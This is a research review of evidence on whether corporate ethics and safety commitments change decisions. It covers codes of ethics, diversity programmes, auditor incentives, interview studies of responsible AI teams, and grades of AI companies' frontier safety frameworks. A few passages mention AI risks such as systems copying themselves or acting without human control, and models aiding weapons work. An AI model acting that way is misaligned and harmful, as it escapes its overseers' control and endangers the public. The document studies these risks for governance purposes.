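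Both groups had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what a detailed code adds to a general statement. In a situation about collecting users' data, 59% of professionals with the code chose one of the two actions, against 46% of those without it. With only about 50 people in each group, this gap could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of that size. The answers also describe intentions, which may not match what people do when they have a deadline and a manager waiting. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, though several found that people with a code made fewer unethical choices.

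A news story seemed to have more influence. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software cheated on emissions tests, said they would write test-evading software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. The researchers had not assigned anyone to hear about the scandal, so students who follow such news may already have been more cautious. But the researchers also suggested showing developers the consequences of similar decisions, which would be easy to test.

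### Assigned responsibility in US workplaces

The best evidence on accountable units comes from decades of employment records. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined the workforce reports that employers file with the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity programmes. It measured how the make-up of management changed within each workplace after it adopted a programme, allowing for national trends and factors such as workplace size and the local labour force.

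Three of the programmes assign responsibility: affirmative action plans, which set yearly goals and usually give someone the job of pursuing them; full-time diversity staff; and committees of people from different departments and levels. Diversity training and evaluations of managers are meant to reduce bias, and mentoring and networking programmes are meant to reduce isolation.

The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. The odds are the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it.

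| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

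Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. The gains were large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. For example, a committee raised black women's share of management from 1.4% to 1.8% in the average workplace that adopted one. Training and evaluations also had better results for white women in workplaces where someone was responsible for diversity.

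Committees have succeeded while gender focal points in aid agencies have a poor record, even though both usually consist of people with other jobs. A focal point was often one junior employee without a job description, while a committee brought together people from several departments and management levels to monitor progress. If this explains the difference, a company could spread responsibility for safety across teams without losing it, as long as senior people took part.

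Evaluating managers on diversity had surprisingly little effect, given how often aid evaluators blamed weak incentives. However, Kalev and colleagues recorded only whether an employer had such evaluations, so they did not distinguish evaluations that decided managers' bonuses from ones that were ignored.

Outside inspection also seemed to matter. Signing a federal contract, which subjected an employer to affirmative action rules, did not by itself increase diversity in management. But after a government compliance review, the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that rules have little effect on daily work when nobody inspects it closely.

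Employers chose their own programmes, so the study cannot prove that the programmes caused the changes. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as a firm's location or long-standing culture, but not of changes that coincide with the programme. For example, a new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and also promote more women. Kalev and colleagues allowed for signs of such events in the two or three years before adoption, and the results changed little. The results were also similar without the data from before 1990, for which managers' memories were least reliable. The records cannot show whether women and black employees rose beyond the lowest ranks of management.

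### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested the effect of changing that incentive.

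Under Gujarat's usual system, auditors who were independent on paper reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%, according to the summary of research by Duflo and colleagues. The false readings were typically just below the limit.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Other engineers repeated a sample of the readings to catch false ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

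Duflo and colleagues found that auditors became more truthful and falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions. The auditors could not close a plant, so accurate information was enough to change behaviour, presumably because owners expected the regulator to act on it.

Because the treatment was assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the workplace study. But the treatment combined random assignment, central payment and repeated readings, so the main comparison cannot show which had the most effect. Adopting only one of them might not produce the same result.

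### How far the results apply to AI companies

AI companies have the most to learn from the Gujarat audit experiment, because a developer that hires an outside group to test its model usually chooses the group, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This gives the testers a reason to avoid reporting bad news, even if nobody asks them to. An industry fund could pay testers a fixed fee, a separate body could assign them to developers, and a second laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests. Any law that requires audits of AI developers will also have to specify who picks the auditor.

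The comparison with Gujarat's pollution audits is weaker on measurement. Particulates have a legal limit, and instruments give roughly the same reading whoever uses them. Two honest laboratories could disagree about whether an AI model gives real help with a weapon, because one wrote better prompts. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors, while only a few companies build the most capable models. With so few clients, testers might hesitate to offend one even if someone other than the company assigned them.

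The checklist studies suggest that an AI company should distrust its checklist completion rates. A safety team could sit in on a random sample of launch reviews and note which questions staff discussed and which they only ticked. But the surgical checklist reminded teams of precautions they already knew, so its results apply best to familiar harms such as bias, for which developers already have checklists.

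The workplace study supports naming someone to answer for safety, but a safety lead may face more resistance than a diversity manager. Changing how a company advertises jobs seldom delays its main product, while a safety lead may need to delay it. On Longwe's account, resistance grows when a policy threatens powerful people. The study cannot establish that an accountable unit would keep its influence against that resistance.

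The code of ethics experiment is too small to show that written principles are useless. It does give a company reason not to treat every engineer having read its principles as evidence that their decisions will change.

AI companies could run better tests of their own. Catastrophes are too rare to measure effectiveness by, but a company could count how often testers finished before the launch date and how often their findings changed a launch. A company with ten product teams could introduce a new review gate to two randomly chosen teams each month and compare them with the teams still waiting. Teams would talk to one another, and those still waiting might start testing earlier, which would make the gate look less effective than it was.

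## Interviews and surveys inside technology companies

Most of what outsiders know about responsible AI work inside companies comes from asking the people who do it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies that involved people working in industry. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

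In the review's studies from 2019 to 2022, testing a model for bias usually depended on a motivated employee doing it without being asked, and some developers discovered biases "by happenstance". Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated staff, regular test procedures, internal audits and oversight committees. At some companies, good documentation of a model's tests now counts towards employees' performance targets.

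Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and have to fit into the product team's timetable and budget. Managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups do worse than large companies because they are fighting to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

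That count covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the problem has shrunk since 2023, although studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe it. The signs of progress are also hard to interpret, because the early and late studies mostly cover different people at different companies. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but a change in attitude doesn't necessarily change decisions.

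The studies drew their participants mostly from the United States and Europe, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly summarising their own findings. Few of the studies were experiments, so this research explains how staff experience neglect much better than it measures what would reduce that neglect.

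More than 120 papers also report that staff lack the necessary knowledge or training. In one study, engineers tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column recording each person's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other details. In another, developers ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Training could help in these cases, provided staff also had time to use it, because they didn't understand what the policy required. Longwe, by contrast, expected training to achieve little because staff already understood what a policy required.

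### Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. These staff rarely faced open opposition. Product teams often said they wanted to help, but they tended to stop helping when it threatened a deadline.

Product managers controlled the time and money. If an ethics specialist found that a dataset was faulty, the specialist often had to ask the product team to pay for a new one from its own budget. Senior leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Many teams consulted the specialists only after training a model, when little time remained to change it. Specialists who joined at the design stage had better experiences, because a team could still change direction easily. A former engineer said that sometimes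 no vice-president was willing to let the ethics team interfere with a launch.

Companies also judged teams by "North Star" metrics, headline figures such as revenue or monthly users. At a company that depended on user engagement, an intern's job was to measure whether the company should slow down some activity on its platform to prevent harm. To persuade anyone, the intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. That required predicting the future, and the intern never saw anyone produce such evidence. Engagement therefore remained the priority by default, whereas a review gate holds a product back by default until it passes review.

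This fits the economists' account of measured and unmeasured work, but Ali and colleagues describe another problem. Specialists spent time trying to invent a metric for ethics, which may not be possible, and so had less time for practices likely to reduce harm. When the specialists gave engineers software for testing fairness, some engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

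Frequent reorganizations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Because the specialists had little formal authority, they relied on people who knew and trusted them. A reorganization could scatter those people across the company, and the commitment could then lose influence even though no one had decided to weaken it.

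Objecting could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who had to raise the alarm if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw no protection for anyone who did. He said people in this position are often too junior to make such decisions. Many interviewees thought the pressure was greater for staff from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. A company's safety unit is only nominally accountable if the person who answers for it lacks seniority and protection.

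### What staff thought would help

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 staff members from 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019, and asked what they would change. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did so as volunteers alongside their official jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

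Most of the organizations acted only under outside pressure. Some employees therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. Another employee collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

Most interviewees imagined an ideal company that would require reviews and reports before releasing any new feature. They also wanted product teams' performance indicators to include responsible AI, and employees to get credit for it in performance reviews. One suggested a separate role for continually assessing a system after launch. Others wanted outside experts to help set standards before release and monitor the results afterwards.

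At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several of the 13 small groups proposed giving veto power to people at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees and board members. If any of them decided that work on a system should stop, nobody could overrule the decision for other reasons. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were not a representative sample of the industry. Their proposal also leaves open how a company could reverse a mistaken veto.

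Later studies suggest that companies have adopted the milder ideas more readily than the veto. Release reviews and specialist posts have become more common. Deng and colleagues report that review boards for algorithms are still rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the main development process.

### How principles shrink to compliance and product quality

By 2023, some companies had the release procedures that Rakova's interviewees had wanted, so researchers could ask whether they worked. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. At the better organized companies, named people had to approve a product at each of several checkpoints. Product teams submitted risk assessments and test results. Ethics staff could demand essential changes before release and schedule less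 urgent ones for later versions.

These procedures gave ethics staff more power to negotiate, but often not enough. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined procedures was asked to help with a major launch three months away and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team considered the ability to answer them a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the product.

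Ethics staff found it much easier to measure problems than to get them fixed. A fix may delay the launch or remove a feature, whereas measuring does neither. One company added a fairness measure to the system its engineers used to compare versions of a product, so they could see it beside the business figures. But a member of the ethics team said getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Many interviewees could describe their measurements in detail but knew little about what product teams had finally decided.

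They relied on three arguments to persuade those teams: the law might require the change, it would improve the product, or it would end a public relations crisis. These arguments could work because product managers already cared about lawsuits, users and headlines. A concern that fitted none of them had little chance of being addressed. One product manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to get such work done if there was no near-term legal risk and the work clearly hurt the product's results.

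To persuade product teams, ethics staff began to shape their requests around what those teams would accept. This can dilute a principle even when everyone involved believes in it. At some companies, their work shifted towards legal compliance, which left less time for explaining a model's decisions to users or giving them more control. One interviewee complained that the team now served the company and the regulators but not the people who would use the product.

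The argument from product quality also favours large groups of users. Suppose a social network has 100 million users, and its filter for abusive messages works badly in a language that 1 million of them speak. Fixing the filter would raise those users' satisfaction by 20 points on a 100-point scale, but the average across all users by only 0.2 points. A redesigned button that raised every user's satisfaction by 0.5 points would look more than twice as valuable. Ahlawat and colleagues describe an engineer who ran into this problem when proposing to promote local civic content. The product team objected that there was too little of this content to affect its main goals.

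Some of the ethics staff did not want the final say. One was frustrated that product teams cut corners to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because they also had to weigh costs and the benefits to users. Others agreed with releasing an imperfect system as an experiment and fixing problems as they appeared. A rejected recommendation is therefore a failure of the commitment only when the product team never seriously considers it, or when nobody has to explain why the benefits justified the risk.

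### What wins support inside a company

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) looked for successes instead of obstacles. They asked 16 people from 13 companies, in industries including finance, healthcare and entertainment, what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Every participant mentioned the fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned the law. Several kept examples of other companies' public failures to use in arguments with colleagues.

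The law has an advantage over an ethics team because the company can't eliminate it by reorganizing. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. In effect, the lawyer can enforce a review even when the ethics team can't. Laws that are not yet in force can also help. A participant from a financial company told Wang and colleagues that the company already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Deng and colleagues found that companies had written policies and created roles because they expected regulation.

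But some legal rules are obstacles. A company that is not allowed to record its users' race or sex will struggle to find out whether its model treats them equally. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues got round such a restriction by collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender. Others said that unclear rules made companies hesitate, or that a blanket requirement created extra work where the risk was low. One worried that doing more than the law required might conflict with a later law.

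Customer demand can also win support, especially where trust matters. A participant from a bank said that customers would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. Another, from a hiring company, said the company would not make a profit without the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that could not afford biased software. In two more recent studies that Deng and colleagues cite, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. A paying customer's request is easier to turn into a sales figure than a general warning about harm, so product managers can use it to justify the work to their bosses.

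Wang and colleagues set out to collect strategies that had worked, so their interviews can't show how often the same strategies failed. One company did responsible AI work but avoided talking about it or doing anything visible, because it feared that journalists would criticise it. Support for such work can also depend on the economy, since several participants had seen it weaken during hiring freezes.

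Legal pressure may also produce procedures that offer little protection. Deng and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues both draw on Lauren Edelman's research on how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Where the law was vague, employers set up offices and procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance even if the employers' practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues see signs that AI companies may be doing the same. They recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

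### When a fairness checklist starts a conversation

AI fairness checklists ask product teams questions such as whom their system might harm and whether they have tested it on different groups of people. Early research found that staff rarely used these checklists in their daily work. Deng and colleagues report that by 2024, Madaio and colleagues had found data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items to suit their product and built them into tools they already used.

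Rewriting a checklist matters because general questions are easy to answer without thinking. If a checklist asks whether a speech recognition system works for "all relevant groups", a busy engineer could just tick yes. If the team instead asks how many errors the system makes with Glaswegian, Nigerian and Indian accents, someone has to find recordings and run a test. But a team that is free to rewrite its checklist can also remove questions it would rather not answer, so someone outside the team should see the changes.

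The effect of a checklist or assessment also depends on what happens after a team completes it. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed doubted that filling in a checklist would immediately change a product, but said it could alert expert reviewers, who might then start a deeper conversation with the team. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Interviewees who knew this arrangement usually liked it because it caught problems that less experienced teams would have missed. At some companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked.

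Checklists tend to become box-ticking when staff have no time to investigate the answers. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared this was happening to their own work. Overly general advice is another cause, and in more than 100 of the 161 papers, researchers complained that tools and guidelines were too abstract for the systems people were building. Many tools also focus on a finished model's output and neglect earlier choices, such as which data to collect or what problem to solve, so a team can complete every item after it has already made the most important decisions.

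This resembles the experience with surgical checklists, where completion rates were a poor measure of how carefully teams used the list. But the research on fairness checklists relies largely on what staff told researchers, and nobody has tested these lists at close to the scale of the hospital studies. The most useful trial would vary whether an expert reads the answers, because interviewees gave more credit to the conversation with that expert than to the list.

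### Are the interviewees just advocates?

This research may be biased because most of the people interviewed were paid to promote responsible AI, or volunteered to, and had an interest in larger teams and more authority. A product manager might describe the same events quite differently, perhaps saying that an ethics specialist arrived late with a vague warning and no evidence that the proposed fix would work. Selection could add to the bias. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The studies may also share participants, because researchers recruited from the same small field, often by asking one participant to suggest the next.

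Ali and colleagues also spoke to four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team, saw no need to, and denied that ethical problems had ever come up around a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to prove much, but they suggest that siloing may be worse than responsible AI specialists realise.

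For a study published in 2024, Bughin surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, the survey found broad agreement that company policies on responsible AI existed, but companies still struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not match the stages of building an AI system. Executives have little reason to exaggerate such difficulties, so the survey is useful support for the claim that policies often fail to reach the work. It doesn't show whether launch pressure is the cause.

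Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, testers and security specialists. Familiarity with ethical principles varied between jobs, and even more among people in the same job. Product managers tended to write guidelines and arrange training, while developers checked models' outputs for bias. Security and privacy staff mainly relied on familiar measures such as encryption and access controls. People therefore seem to act on the part of a shared commitment that most resembles their existing work, so a risk outside everyone's usual work could easily go unaddressed.

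Familiarity with government initiatives on AI, particularly the EU's AI Act, was the strongest predictor of familiarity with the principles. This is consistent with the interview findings on the influence of law, but people who care about ethics may be more likely to read about both. Baldwin and colleagues recruited participants through online forums and a website that pays people to take surveys, and relied on participants' own accounts of their knowledge and practice. The survey is therefore better evidence of how widely awareness varies than of how often product teams overrule specialists.

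The objection makes the interviews weaker evidence of how common neglect is, but not of how it happens. The accounts include details unflattering to the specialists, such as their difficulty defining fairness or saying what their work had achieved. Researchers could settle more of the disagreement by following a single launch and asking the product manager, the engineers and the ethics specialist about the same decision.

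### From fairness to catastrophic risk

Most of this research concerns fairness, privacy and the ability to explain a model's decisions, with little on catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Deng and colleagues point out that most of the studies also covered older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. They call for research inside developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed of work and the size of the risks may create different problems.

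Pressure to launch probably affects work on catastrophic risk as well as fairness, because it comes from competition and deadlines more than from the type of harm. But the arguments that win support for fairness work may be less effective for catastrophic risk. A bank that buys a biased lending model may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has reason to demand a better one. A customer who uses a chatbot to write emails loses nothing directly if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Safeguards against that danger may even annoy the customer by blocking harmless questions, so the argument from product quality could work against safety.

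Leaders who care little about fairness may, however, care a great deal about catastrophe. One participant told Wang and colleagues about people deeply committed to AI safety who could be persuaded to care about fairness only when someone presented it as part of safety and of long-term benefit to people. A catastrophic-risk team might have more influence at a company led by such people than the fairness teams in these studies had.

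Fairness advocates can point to real scandals at other companies, and one participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said that nothing had been more effective. People trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened would have a harder time producing evidence, because they must rely on test results and imagined scenarios. People interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that many of the product leaders they dealt with already dismissed more ordinary AI risks as hypothetical.

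## Assessments of AI companies' published safety commitments

The number of AI companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). Researchers and campaigners now grade companies on these frameworks and on other public promises.

### How outsiders grade a document

Graders list what they think a good policy should contain and score a company's documents against each item. Suppose one item is a promise to stop training any model the company can't make safe. Company A gets full marks because its policy contains that promise, while Company B gets none because its policy doesn't mention stopping. A year later, both companies are training such a model. A's chief executive overrules the policy and continues, while B's managers decide to stop. If neither company publishes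 what happened, A keeps the better grade.

A good score shows that a company has made a clear promise, but not that the promise has changed a decision. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. A clear promise is still useful, because staff can remind managers of it and outsiders can notice when the company breaks it.

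### Twelve frameworks and the best of each

In December 2025, SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

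Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing clause for every criterion. For example, OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but 0% for having a risk committee of managers, for which G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. The hypothetical company would have both and score 90% on each. Across all 65 criteria, it would score 54%, three times the median.

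| Area | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk to accept and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The frameworks describe review checkpoints much better than they describe who is accountable. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But only Anthropic described in any detail a senior official responsible for these risks, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

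The scores depend on SaferAI's choices. SaferAI took its criteria from a paper that several of its own staff had written, and it had helped G42 write the framework that ranked third. Another grader might draw the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) elsewhere. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The 54% also needs some caution because it shows only that some company has been willing to write each clause, not that one company could carry them all out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause came from a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

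### A vague clause beside a testable one

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, the company replaced the years with "historical rates" and removed the 2x example.

Suppose that from 2020 to 2024 researchers took 12 months on average to halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability, and that with a new model's help they take 5. Progress is now 2.4 times as fast (12/5). Under the old wording, an outsider with these figures could argue strongly that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, the company could choose 2025 as its baseline. If researchers took 8 months that year, progress is only 1.6 times as fast (8/5). The company could then say that this is not "substantial" and conclude, without misreporting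 anything, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The old clause also had gaps. "E.g." made the doubling an example rather than a limit, and people could disagree about how to measure progress. But critics could base their arguments on a specific number and time period.

Small changes in verbs can make a commitment impossible to break. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August it said only that it "may notify" them, which would be true whether or not it did. The South Korean company Naver made a commitment that is much easier to check. It says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, so anyone with the dates of the tests could tell whether it had missed one.

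Some thresholds also depend on competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could stop applying to Meta's model once a rival releases an equally dangerous one. If every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards while each still follows its own policy.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. They think the current frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own methods than to letting outsiders hold companies to account.

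### The case for flexible wording

Companies have reasons for wanting this flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Others argue that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. Cohere left out the danger of AI systems acting or copying themselves without human control because it considered the research on that danger immature. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

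A precise threshold can be wrong. If a company ties its safeguards to a score on a biology test, and researchers later find that the test predicts little about real weapons work, strict compliance wastes effort and may miss the danger. The rapid pace of the technology is therefore a fair explanation for low scores on setting thresholds, where even the best clauses combined reach only 39%.

It explains the gaps in governance much less well. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company can appoint them without predicting what its next model can do. It could let its staff change the tests and still commit to who decides, when they decide, and whether it publishes their reasons.

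### What companies promised the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each company had outside experts try to make its model misbehave and whether it reported the model's limitations. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked.

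Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each of the 16 companies) and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole group then settled the rest. The commitments were thus so loosely worded that two people who had studied them closely often disagreed on whether a company had kept them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst with 4 (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

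The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%. Half the companies made no models that generate sound or images, so many got their points without having to take any action. The eight that did still averaged 84%. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, 17%. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores they report.

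Part of this gap reflects what companies publish rather than how well they protect their weights. Labels on images are meant to be seen, and six of the eight companies sat on the committee steering a shared industry standard for them. Describing security defences in full would help thieves, so a company could protect its weights well, publish nothing about how it does so, and score zero. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own. Yet for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so companies didn't need to stay completely silent.

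The companies scored low on their promise to empower their trust and safety teams, which bears directly on whether a commitment reaches decisions. The researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection provided evidence of one. Both qualified because their teams took part in checks before launch and could block malicious users. OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, did not get this point.

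The study cannot show what the commitments achieved. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies advertise anyway. The study also gave companies credit for good steps that their other actions worked against. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

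### The AI Safety Index and the gaps in public knowledge

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies and not just their frameworks. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, including news reports and the companies' survey answers. The index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ on preventing a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

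The reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release over executives' objections. They advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess a model's risks before staff use it widely. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

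The index and the SaferAI assessment can give different results because they measure different things. xAI's framework scored 16% with SaferAI, close to the median, because it contains some fairly specific passages. But xAI failed the index, whose reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is risky in itself for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. However, someone who wants to misuse the model can leave those controls out. Axios cautions that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its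 concerns. Four companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey, so the reviewers knew less about them. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies, but the institute has an obvious interest in believing this.

Outsiders know far less about whether companies follow their safety frameworks than about what the frameworks contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found few outside assessments of compliance. Most frameworks were recent, companies had published little about how they applied them, and there were no standardised external audits. Researchers also lacked evidence on what stops companies from keeping their commitments and how the frameworks fit into companies' wider risk management.

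There is some evidence that thresholds can affect companies' decisions. By their own accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Safety frameworks are supposed to lead to this kind of decision.

These assessments are not fully independent of one another. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote SaferAI's assessment and led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the White House study and was in that report's writing group. The assessments' agreement that companies disclose too little is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate groups would be.

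### When a framework becomes a legal duty

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks bad publicity. Once the law requires a framework, a company that breaks its commitments may also face a fine or a lawsuit. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For these laws, the table also draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The European details come from Stelling and colleagues and from Bengio and colleagues.

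| Law or code | In effect from | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state, which has begun registering developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
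| EU code of practice | Published in 2025 | Send a framework to the EU's AI Office; report serious incidents | The AI Office |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but not Meta. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, so the regulator may be able to read documents that outside graders can't. The index's reviewers urged Mistral, for example, to publish a full framework even though it had signed the code.

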